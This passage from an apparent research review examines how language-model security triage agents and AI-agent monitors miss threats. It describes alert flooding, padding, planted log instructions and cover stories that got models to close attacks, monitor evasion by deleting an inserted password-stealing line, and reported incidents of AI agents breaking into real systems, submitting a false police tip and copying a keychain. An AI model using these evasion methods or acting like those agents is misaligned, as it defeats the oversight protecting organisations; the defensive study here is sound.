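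The summary shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier mistakes and did the bookkeeping for the model, all at the same time. Şenol's other experiment partly separates these effects by revealing math problems gradually over four to nine turns and either keeping or removing the model's own replies. Keeping them lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69%, so earlier replies can hurt performance even in a short conversation.

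Şenol also looked for signs that could warn an operator who doesn't know the right answers, such as disagreement between repeated answers, contradictions in the reasoning and differences between repeated replies. None gave a reliable warning across models. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity of its replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between its answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after most of the accuracy had been lost. A model that has misread the situation can still reason consistently from that misreading.

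Even an operator who knows the right answers needs to check many of the model's answers to detect a drop in accuracy. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. By Şenol's calculation, 20 answers from one conversation give an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it is at least 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers the minimum detectable drop to about 10 points. A security team that plants known threats to check its triage agent should therefore combine results from many sessions.

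These models are old and mostly small. Şenol also tried the newer Gemma 4 31B but excluded it because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. The collapse may be less severe in current models, although *LEAPS* shows that they also have trouble keeping track of changes.

### When a work trace raises suspicion

Added text can also make a judge more suspicious without hiding any evidence. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant test, detailed accounts of the assistant's work raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Misses fell from 1.4% to zero, even though the longest account falsely claimed that the assistant had checked the requirement that the recommendation violated.

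Qwen3-Next 80B was affected most, wrongly rejecting 58% of sound recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest. Its stated confidence didn't help identify these errors, averaging 94 out of 100 for wrong rejections and 95 for correct acceptances. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, since the second-longest account led to slightly more wrong rejections (98%) than the longest.

About 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Chen and colleagues then labeled each review with its restaurant, and this explanation disappeared. With the longest account, the false alarm rate fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B. A triage system could similarly label every log line with its machine and user.

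Labels didn't remove the whole effect. Three of the five overseers still became more suspicious as the accounts got longer, apparently because they treated any claim they couldn't confirm as a sign of error. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarizing the account before the overseer sees it. But in their test the overseer could always see the decisive review, so it never needed the account. In a coding transcript, the model's own explanation may be the only evidence of what it was trying to do.

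### Filtering and summarizing the evidence

A summary can't give an ideal judge any information that was not in the evidence, so it can only help a judge that uses the full text badly. Whether it reduces misses depends on how often it leaves out the decisive line. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent closes 20% of real threats when it reads everything, 5% when it reads a summary that contains the decisive line, and all of them when the line is missing. If the summary omits the line in a share q of cases, the agent closes

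0.05(1 − q) + q

of the threats. This is lower than 20% only if q is below about 16%. If the agent closes just 8% of threats when it reads the full text, q has to be below about 3%. The better a model handles long inputs, the harder it is for a summary to be worth the risk.

Exact repetition is the safest material to remove first. Zheng and colleagues replaced the old copies of files in a coding agent's context with one current version. This cut input by 9% to 50%, and the agent completed about as many tasks. But the same method could hide an attack from a monitor. If a coding model inserts a line that steals passwords, runs the program and then deletes the line, the current version of the file looks clean. A monitor needs a record of each change, though not necessarily every copy of the file. Summarizing repeated log lines poses a similar risk. A summary that counts 287 login attempts on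 one account must also show that the last one succeeded.

Model-written summaries are more flexible but harder to trust. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of judges that approve or block a hacking agent's commands, describes three options for what the judge sees: only the proposed command and a fixed policy, the full transcript, or a transcript in which another copy of the judge's model has summarized each tool's output. The summarizer may overlook the same things as the judge, and the judge can't recover what the summary leaves out.

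Yang, Muhamed and colleagues had one model extract the relevant facts from a transcript into a list, and a second model judge only the list. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, this raised the average difference between Sonnet 4.5's scores for forbidden and permitted transfers from near zero to more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale for most kinds of violation. But the extraction model got separate instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor got one general instruction to look for suspicious behavior. Part of the gain probably came from telling the model what to look for, which an operator could do without discarding any evidence.

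The lists also failed to convey why some payments mattered together. In some transcripts, the agent avoided a ban on one payment of $9,500 by making three of $3,100. The list included all the payments, but its neutral wording sometimes made them look ordinary, and the second model rated them as less suspicious.

Martin and Roger tested two remedies that keep the full text. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for dangerous actions helped it detect obvious attacks, but not subtle ones with 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. Having the monitor judge the transcript repeatedly as it grew also helped, because an attack was sometimes still recent when a check ran. Repeated checks require more computation and create more chances for a false alarm.

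An operator who uses summaries can measure their main risk by planting known threats in long evidence and checking whether each summary keeps the decisive line. Having the agent judge the same cases from the full evidence shows the length at which it starts to miss threats. The operator could then set the closing policy to send any alert with longer evidence to a person.

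## Tests against attackers who add noise or cover stories

In those experiments, the extra material came from ordinary activity or from the researchers. An intruder who knows that a language model reads the alerts could add material on purpose by setting off many false alerts (flooding), lengthening the evidence behind one alert (padding), or writing a misleading explanation into a field that the logs record (a cover story). Researchers have tested cover stories on model triage agents, but the effects of flooding and deliberate padding on these agents have to be inferred from tests on other systems.

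### Flooding before language models

In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that automated alert flooding (*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2008). Stick and a similar tool called Snot read the public rules of Snort, a free intrusion detection system, and sent traffic that matched them. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) describes three possible harms: the detector's storage fills up, alerts arrive faster than it can record them, or the analyst can't find the real attacks among the false ones. An attacker may therefore flood a network to hide a real break-in, according to *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008).

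Snort's developers made alert floods harder to produce by ignoring traffic outside an established connection, so an attacker needed at least three packets per alert instead of one. Tedesco and Aickelin limited the number of alerts instead. On a recorded 80-second attack, they allowed an initial burst of ten alerts of the same kind and then one per second, which cut the total from 300,299 to 109. The filter discarded the rest, so it would almost certainly have discarded alerts from a real attack that triggered the same kind of alert. They calculated that storing the repeats as one alert with a count and exact times would take 0.75 MB instead of 472 MB. A triage agent could read that record as a single alert.

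MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a public catalog of attacks on AI, describes how an attacker could swamp the human reviewers of AI agents with low-severity events. No published study appears to have deliberately flooded a language-model triage agent and counted the real threats it dismissed. None of the 56 experiments in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* does this, and Tsegai and colleagues start each investigation from a single alert. Ndichu and colleagues list robustness against attackers among the persistent gaps in the 119 works they reviewed.

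Cloud operators already face floods of alerts caused by faults rather than attackers. *AlertGuardian* (2026), a system for handling these floods, filters out noisy alerts before a language model analyzes the rest. Such a filter could also remove alerts about a real attack if they resemble the noise. A similar failure happened by accident in Canale's simulation, where a stream of harmless new software made the monitor discount the signal that would have exposed malicious programs.

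An attacker might need only a little noise to stop a rule from raising alerts on its own. Under Canale's weighting formula, once a rule fires more than eight times a day, even a signal with a score of 0.9 weighs less than 0.5 and can't raise an alert without a second rule. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could exploit this without setting off other alerts.

### Running out of money instead of time

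A flood of alerts would exhaust a triage agent's computing budget sooner if each alert cost more to process. In Canale's simulation, a call to Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds and cost about $0.009, and a call to the smaller flash-lite took 0.9 seconds and cost $0.0008. The detectors processed a whole day of events for $0.0001, so nearly all of the cost came from the model, even though it read only 85 alerts a day.

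Suppose a flood adds 100,000 alerts that all reach triage. The table applies the measured cost per alert, including that of AIDA, the multi-role system that Tsegai and colleagues designed. It assumes that people take 20 minutes per alert.

| Who triages the alerts | Cost | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | $80 | 25 hours |
| Gemini 4 | $900 | 169 hours |
| AIDA with GPT-4.1 | $11,000 | – |
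| People | – | 33,000 hours |

Within a day, eight copies of Gemini 4 could finish work that would take people more than 4,000 eight-hour shifts. An agent without a spending limit is much harder to overwhelm than a team of analysts.

A spending limit changes this. Suppose the operator caps spending on Gemini 4 at $10 a day, about 13 times the normal cost in the simulation and enough to pay for around 1,100 calls. If 10,000 alerts arrive and the agent takes them in random order, it reads 11% of them and leaves 89% of the real threats unread, even though it judges the alerts it reads as well as before.

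An attacker would first have to get a flood of noise past the monitor, which reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals and then to 85 alerts. Because the monitor groups signals by person, device or service, noise from one stolen laptop would probably produce few alerts.

Some deployed agents respond to events that outsiders can cause. Microsoft offers a triage agent that runs whenever a supported alert appears and resolves the alerts it judges false. Supported alerts include employees' reports of suspicious emails and signs of password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts. The agent needs computing capacity reserved by the customer. It skips alerts that are already resolved, so Microsoft tells customers to disable any rules that would resolve them automatically. This removes a filter that could have handled some of the alerts in a flood.

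Microsoft's *Agents error messages* lists a "Throttled" error for agents that exceed their capacity. It also lists a 30-minute limit per run, which an agent may exceed under high load. Such failures do less harm if the alert stays open for a person to review than if the system closes it because no verdict arrived.

An attacker could also make each investigation more expensive. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool to raise the cost of a request by up to 658 times across six models, while the agents still completed their tasks. These were general agents, not triage agents. The same multiple would raise the cost of a Gemini 4 verdict from $0.009 to about $6. The attacker would need control of a tool that the agent calls, such as an outside address lookup service. A spending limit per alert would contain the damage, as long as any alert that reaches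 the limit goes to a person.

Security organizations recognize the general risk. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes attackers who send ordinary requests in bulk to exploit pay-per-use billing. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications.

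*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes running the agent only when someone touches a decoy, such as a storage folder that no legitimate work uses. In the paper's example, an account with a million events a day and one alert per 10,000 events would otherwise need 100 investigations a day. With a decoy, the cost depends only on how often someone touches it, so an intruder who recognizes the decoy could still raise the cost by touching it repeatedly. The system limits this somewhat by grouping activity with the same identity, credential, address and resource into one session, which ends after 15 minutes without such activity.

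### How to test flooding

A direct test would keep a set of real threats and ordinary alerts fixed, then add attacker-made alerts at one, ten and a hundred times the normal volume. The added alerts would involve unrelated machines and accounts in some versions, and come from the same rule, machine or account as a real threat in others. The agent would triage every version in fresh sessions and in one long session, with and without a spending limit.

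With fresh sessions, no spending limit and a flood on unrelated machines, the agent's verdicts should stay the same apart from random variation, because neither its prompts nor its search results would change much. The other conditions would then show what causes any rise in missed threats:

| Misses rise only when | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| the flood involves the same machine or account | noisier evidence |
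| the agent works in one long session | carry-over from earlier verdicts |
| the agent has a spending limit | unread alerts or shorter investigations |

The experimenters would also need the false-alarm rate on ordinary alerts, to tell whether the agent requires more evidence before flagging a threat or has become worse at distinguishing threats from harmless activity. The "uninvestigated rate" that Ndichu and colleagues define, the share of alerts that get no verdict, would separate unread threats from wrongly closed ones. A comparison with an equally large flood of ordinary false alarms would show whether deliberate noise does more harm than accidental noise.

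Reusing the same threats at every volume would reduce the number the test needs. If the flood switches 5% of the threats from escalated to closed and 1% from closed to escalated, about 290 threats are enough to detect the four-point rise in closed threats. Using separate threats would take roughly 600 per volume.

### Padding one alert

Canale tested deliberate padding only in program files, and a classifier rather than a language model judged them. Adding random data to the end of 1,000 malicious files hid none of them from the classifier, and adding data from harmless programs hid at most 1%. Padding calculated from the classifier's parameters hid 2.6% with 1 KB and 16.8% with 10 KB. Tailoring the padding to the classifier therefore mattered much more than making it longer, but an outsider usually can't see the classifier's parameters.

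The closest evidence for language models concerns the unintended effects of long inputs. For example, monitors missed dangerous actions more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless work. Nobody chose that work to distract the monitors, so deliberate padding could do more harm, unless its unusual length reveals the attack.

Operators can limit how much text reaches the model, but the limit may remove evidence. Canale's system cuts the details of each event to 400 characters, so an attacker can't fill the context with one very long field. But its limit of 25 events left the attack out of some alerts even without deliberate padding.

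*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) replaces wordy logs with short records of what changed in a system. The records refer to free text but do not include it. This reduced the text a model had to read by 88.8%. In each configuration, all 50 attempts to insert instructions failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The method suits evidence such as a change in permissions, but sometimes the free text itself is the evidence, such as a command that shows what a program was about to do.

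### Instructions and cover stories in the logs

An attacker can send text to a triage agent because logs copy some user input exactly. Manivannan and Alharthi list examples such as the names of stored files, the parameters of a request and the name a program reports for itself. An attacker could fill such a field with an instruction to the model or a cover story that makes the attack look like legitimate work.

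Fixed instructions planted in fields that attackers could write almost never got a model to close an attack in Canale's tests. When about half of those fields contained the instructions, the text reached flash-lite in 13 attacks and Gemini 4 in seven, but neither model closed an attack because of it. When every such field in the attacks' own events contained them, flash-lite closed one attack because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text. About 10% of verdicts changed between paired runs for other reasons, so flash-lite's one closure may be chance.

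This resistance isn't universal. Canale cites work by Karanjai and colleagues in which instructions planted in logs succeeded up to 88% of the time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which misleading log data led server-management agents to compromise their own systems. A filter that used the structure of the data later blocked the attacks.

Cover stories worked much better than instructions. Canale's automated attacker received only the model's verdicts and could try again after each failure, up to eight tries against flash-lite but only four against Gemini 4, to limit costs.

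| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Others closed after one try | 22% of 27 | 17% of 24 |
| Others closed within four tries | 37% | 17% |
| Others closed within eight tries | 56% | not tested |
| With the closing policy, all tries | 30% | 8% |

Without the closing policy, flash-lite closed 34 of the 46 attacks with or without a cover story, and Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28. The samples are small, so the true rate behind the 56% could be anywhere from about 35% to 75%, and the one behind the 17% from 5% to 37%. With four tries each, the gap between the two models could be due to chance.

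It helps to check cover stories against evidence that the attacker can't edit, such as an on-call schedule or a separate record of approved changes. Canale told the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a cover story contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

The figures for repeated tries probably overstate the danger from an attacker who has to practice on the live system. That attacker may not learn the verdict after each try. Flash-lite also labeled the case malicious in 85% of attempts, and Gemini 4 did so in 81%, so an analyst would usually have been alerted before the next try. The success rate after one try is more realistic for this kind of attacker.

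Attackers could still benefit from practicing on another model. Canale reused texts written for the two Gemini models against the small Qwen3-4B. After supervised tuning alone, Qwen3-4B closed attacks in 28% of prompts without the texts and 36% to 40% with them. After further training with reinforcement learning, it closed attacks in 15% of prompts without the texts and 13% to 21% with them, so the texts had little or no average effect on that version.

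Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the fields filled in by the cloud provider from those written by users. Code that links events would use only the provider's fields, and the model would receive the users' text in a short, clearly marked block. Their prototype follows the first rule but not the second. An operator could also have the agent judge each alert twice, with and without the users' text, and send the alert to a person if the agent closes it only when the text is included. Nobody has tested this, and it would double the number of model calls.

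### How redundant alerts protect against a wrong verdict

Canale also ran the attacker against the complete pipeline. Of the 25 attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict, only eight had an alert containing text that the attacker could write. Gemini 4 closed one of the eight on a second run with no added text, so the attacker targeted the other seven. It had four rounds per attack and hid none of them. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of the attacks, but both had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

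The arithmetic of redundancy is simple. If an agent closes each alert about an attack with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it closes all n alerts with probability

qⁿ

Without cover stories, q was 28% for Gemini 4 in this pipeline. At that rate, the model would miss 8% of attacks that raise two alerts and 2% of those that raise three. The eight attacks raised 22 alerts, an average of almost three each.

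A cover story raises q only for alerts that contain the attacker's text. If an attacker gets all of those closed, the attack is lost with probability qᵏ, where k is the number of other alerts. If there are no other alerts, the attack is certain to be lost. Alerts from separate systems therefore protect better than several alerts that repeat the same text. They also make it less likely that one misunderstanding leads the agent to close every alert. When one misunderstanding can do that, the probability of losing the attack stays near q however many alerts there are.

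The pipeline lost none of the seven attacks, but seven are too few to show that it is safe. The result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 41%, and Gemini 4 lost four attacks in the later simulated periods without anyone targeting them. Redundancy also adds work. The complete pipeline opened 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 for a simpler version that didn't spread evidence between linked people and devices.

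Merging related alerts would reduce that work and make a flood of alerts easier to handle, but it could remove the protection of judging each alert separately. If the agent reads all the alerts about an incident together and gives one verdict, a convincing cover story in one of them could close the whole incident. An operator could instead merge the alerts only for the human reviewers, have the agent judge each one separately, and close the incident only if every verdict is benign. That would keep the redundancy but require more model calls and produce more false alarms.

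## Evidence from working security teams and AI developers

Security teams run triage agents on live alert queues with real base rates, so their records could show whether a model misses more threats on busy days. Most published results from deployments measure how fast the agent works, how many alerts it closes or how satisfied its users are. Few report how many of the closed alerts were real threats, and without that number nobody can tell whether a higher alert volume makes the agent worse at triage.

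### Two trials on real alerts

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026) describes an agent for a university SOC that employs students as tier-1 analysts. The agent used gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on local hardware so that no data left the network. It searched logs, looked up addresses and drafted a report with a verdict for an analyst to review.

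Two researchers, working as entry-level analysts, processed eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent. The agent saved time on seven of the eight, and the paper reports an average saving of about 40%, which seems to exclude the ticket on which the agent was slower. Total time for all eight tickets fell by 36%, from 105 minutes to 68.

The researchers alternated which method came first, and the order made a large difference:

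| Order | Average by hand | Average with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 56% |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 4% |

Someone handling a ticket a second time already knows much of the answer, which favors the agent in the first row and manual work in the second. Counting only first attempts, tickets took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, though the tickets were different. A time saving of about a third is therefore plausible, but eight tickets are too few to establish it. The testers also acknowledge that they built the tool themselves.

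The study gives no error rate but describes one wrong verdict. An alert reported a possible database attack disguised with a command called REVERSE. The agent called it malicious because the rule had matched and a reputation service had flagged the address, and it recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to look at the traffic, the agent found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name and changed its verdict. An analyst read every report in this trial, so a person would also have reviewed any attack the agent wrongly closed, but a team with 10,000 alerts a day can't read every report.

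*WARDEN* (Zane, 2026), a master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, tested an agent that escalates when in doubt. Fixed rules first close alerts that exactly match a known false alarm, and a model checks the near matches. An investigator built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles the rest. It classifies each alert as a false positive, a true positive or a case for human review. If the alert is severe or the investigator's confidence is low, a second agent challenges the verdict.

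The fixed rules resolved 15% of 60 alerts from a working company network, taking a tenth of a second each. The average time across all 60 was 233 seconds, which implies that the others averaged about four and a half minutes. Analysts who rated the results on a dashboard were satisfied 90% of the time.

Analyst satisfaction is a weak substitute for a false-negative rate. An analyst may be satisfied with a well-argued closure that is wrong. Zane also counts escalation as a valid outcome, so an agent could satisfy its reviewers by escalating often. The sample is too small to reveal many misses. If 1% of alerts were real threats, a sample of 60 would include at least one less than half the time.

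The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* examined fatigue in the people using the AI. It found that analysts with a product from the vendor Dropzone AI finished investigations 45–61% faster, were 22–29% more accurate, and kept their work complete and detailed even when tired. These results support giving analysts such a tool, but they don't show whether the tool's own verdicts stay accurate under load.

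### Surveys of ignored alerts

*As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, August 2026) reported on a survey of 250 security professionals. The research firm ViB ran the survey for Prophet Security, which sells AI triage. According to Prophet's own summary, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), 40% of respondents used AI in their SOC, and the average organization left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated.

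The headline doesn't fit Prophet's earlier results. Kohgadai (2025) reported in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* that about 40% of alerts went uninvestigated, based on a survey of nearly 300 people. If the two surveys are comparable, that share fell while AI adoption grew. That isn't good evidence that AI helped either, because the respondents may have differed, and the 2026 summary doesn't compare the share in teams with and without AI.

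Other surveys give much higher numbers. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) presents a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams, commissioned the survey, as TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) points out. Vectra AI, another vendor, surveyed 1,450 professionals, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. The most recent figure comes from a Dropzone AI survey, which Kelly's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (2026) reported in November.

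| Company behind the survey | Reported in | Alerts not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security | Kohgadai, 2025 | about 40% |
| Prophet Security | Kohgadai, 2026 | 28% |
| Crogl | Crogl, 2026 | 63% |
| Vectra AI | Techzine | 63% |
| Dropzone AI | Kelly, 2026 | 55% |

A range of 28% to 63% is too wide to give a single industry-wide rate. The surveys probably differ in what they count as an alert and as an investigation, and respondents may be guessing. Every company in the table also has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper from the training organization SANS, puts the share at nearly half in many organizations.

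These figures matter for judging a triage agent because, without one, alerts often go unreviewed. An agent that wrongly closes 40% of the real threats among unread alerts still finds the other 60%, which the team would have missed. The same agent does harm if it replaces people who were reading those alerts carefully. Neither comparison shows whether the agent gets worse as the number of alerts grows.

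### How far teams trust the verdicts

Kelly reports that 39% of respondents in the Dropzone survey had AI in full production, though trust is still lacking, according to the headline. Brett Candon, a vice president at Dropzone, says many teams face a delicate balance.

Two other surveys measured this distrust. The security company Filigran questioned 168 security leaders at a trade fair in June 2026, and only 8% would trust AI to make security decisions without human approval (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*). In Prophet's survey, no respondent let AI act entirely without supervision. Analysts may be even more cautious in practice. Singh and colleagues, cited by Banstola and colleagues, studied more than 3,000 queries that SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for explanations, scripts and summaries, and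 made the decisions themselves.

Teams in Prophet's survey that already used AI, about 100 of them, could name several ways of checking its verdicts:

| Check on the AI's verdicts | Share of teams using AI |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every verdict before closure | 57% |
| Senior analysts check a sample | 40% |
| Tests on labeled data or simulated attacks | 32% |
| Accuracy figures from the vendor | 19% |
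| No formal process | 5% |

Apparently, 43% of these teams let at least some alerts close without a person reading the verdict. The other 57% have a safeguard, but it depends on people reading a long run of mostly correct closures, the kind of work that produces alert fatigue.

Thirty percent of the AI users said that the verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. But when real threats are rare, an agent can score high on both agreement and accuracy by closing every alert.

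### Alerts that AI tools set off

AI tools are also adding to the alert queue. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) analyzed 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated triage. About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools, and the monthly number of these rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

Most of the AI-related alerts come from harmless activity. Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords and download packages, and the older rules flag all of this as the start of an intrusion. Even the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app set off a ransomware rule. Fishbein classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as real security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as attacks. The confirmed attacks came from outsiders, who used methods such as phishing emails with the names of AI companies, and none came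 from an organization's own agent.

The growth has hardly changed the overall base rate so far. Even if these alerts multiplied tenfold, they would make up only about 4% of the total. They may still make individual verdicts harder. An unexplained command on an employee's computer used to be a strong sign of an intruder, but now the employee's coding agent may have run it. Some of the agents' commands are dangerous even when there is no intruder. One agent that needed a single password copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file.

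Intezer's system suppressed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, closing them without any analyst seeing them. It escalated 5.4% and marked the rest for follow-up. Fishbein doesn't say how many of the real risks were among the suppressed alerts. The system judged only 79.8% of the alerts benign, so it closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, that it hadn't judged benign. There may be good reasons, such as a customer's standing exception, but these would be the first closures to recheck.

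### What a 99.93% closure rate leaves out

The security company Rapid7 advertises a figure of 99.93% for its alert triage product. *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* calls this "accuracy" in its title and a "benign alert closure rate" in its text, but doesn't define either term or report how many attacks the product closed. The figure has two natural readings, and neither gives a false-negative rate.

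The 99.93% figure could mean that the product closes that share of benign alerts. Out of 10,000 alerts with 10 real threats, it would then escalate only 7 of the 9,990 benign ones, which would save analysts a great deal of work. But this measure doesn't count how many of the ten real threats the product closed, so an agent that closed every alert would score 100%.

The other reading is that 99.93% of the closed alerts were benign, so that 7 closures in 10,000 were real threats. What this implies depends on the base rate. For an agent that closes nearly everything:

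| Base rate | Share of real threats closed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 70% |
| 0.01% | An agent that closed all of them would still score 99.99% |

The statistic is consistent with both the good triage agent in the first row and the useless one in the last. Rapid7 also says its platform processes more than 8 trillion alerts a week. Since 0.07% of 8 trillion is 5.6 billion, most of these "alerts" are presumably raw events that no analyst would have read.

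### Who reads the flags about AI agents

AI developers have the same triage problem when they monitor their own models. OpenAI's account suggests that few flags reach human reviewers. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. No real session triggered an alert at the highest severity level. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, which safety and security teams reviewed, and many of these came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

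That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read carefully, so the bigger risk is that the monitor misses incidents. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, along with others. Those reports are a useful check because they didn't depend on the monitor. But employees report what they notice, so a monitor could catch every conspicuous incident and still miss subtle ones.

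Anthropic has used a model to read flags on a far larger scale. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

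Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that were flagged. Human reviewers spending one minute on each transcript would have needed 153,000 hours, or about 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

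Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 60%. Anthropic also knew what the incidents looked like when it designed the search. The earlier failure occurred because the fourth incident was missing from the material searched, so better verdicts from Claude could not have recovered it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another measure, which relies less on later review. A classifier monitors for models probing or escaping a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore interrupts a test, which does little harm compared with an unnoticed break-in.

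### METR's review and the gaps in coverage

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues, partly on the basis of its monitoring of internal use, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

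Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

A commentary on the same report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that monitoring didn't cover all use of AI agents at the company and that there were simple ways to turn it off. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The security-test incidents all happened in an area where Anthropic monitored only 0.2% of activity. If the sample is random, an incident confined to one transcript has a 1-in-500 chance of coming up for review.

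An incident in Philadelphia also went unnoticed for weeks. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

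Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The delay alone doesn't show that triage failed. The task may have had no monitor, the monitor may have raised no flag, a triage agent may have closed a flag, or investigating and reporting may have taken the time. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and only closing the flag would be a mistake in triage.

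### Why missed threats go uncounted

Security teams and AI developers have a reliable count of false alarms but almost no count of the real threats they closed by mistake. People investigate escalated alerts, so a team soon learns how many were false alarms. A closed alert usually gets no further attention, so the team learns that it was a real threat only if the damage is discovered some other way.

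If an operator tells the agent to escalate less, every number on the dashboard can improve while the agent closes more alerts about real threats. Operators are most likely to give that instruction when alert volume is high, so a team could cause something like alert fatigue in its agent without noticing.

Later incidents are an unreliable measure of how many real threats a team missed. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved serious. But a team learns this only if someone notices the damage and traces it back to the alert, and the most successful intruders are the least likely to be noticed.

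### Random audits of closed alerts

An operator can estimate the missing number by picking closed alerts at random and having a person investigate them from scratch. That person shouldn't see the agent's verdict or explanation, since either could sway the result.

The required sample is large because missed threats are rare. In the invented day from the first section, the agent closed 9,400 of 10,000 alerts, and 10 of those were real threats, or 1 in 940. If an audit covers n closures, the probability that it includes no missed threat is

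(1 − 1/940)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 2,800. At 20 minutes each, an audit of that size takes around 940 hours, or 117 eight-hour shifts. It would occupy about two people full time for a quarter.

On average, this audit would find three missed threats. Three in 2,800 closures is about 10 a day, and since the agent catches 90 a day, its estimated false-negative rate is 10%. The estimate is rough, because the audit could find three by chance if the true rate were anywhere from about 2% to 25%. As a rule of thumb, finding no missed threats in n closures shows only that the true share of closures that are missed threats is probably below 3/n.

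The simple version of the audit becomes impractical when real threats are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 alerts are real and the agent closes 5% of those 10, about one in 19,000 closures is a missed threat. The audit would then need a sample of about 57,000 closures.

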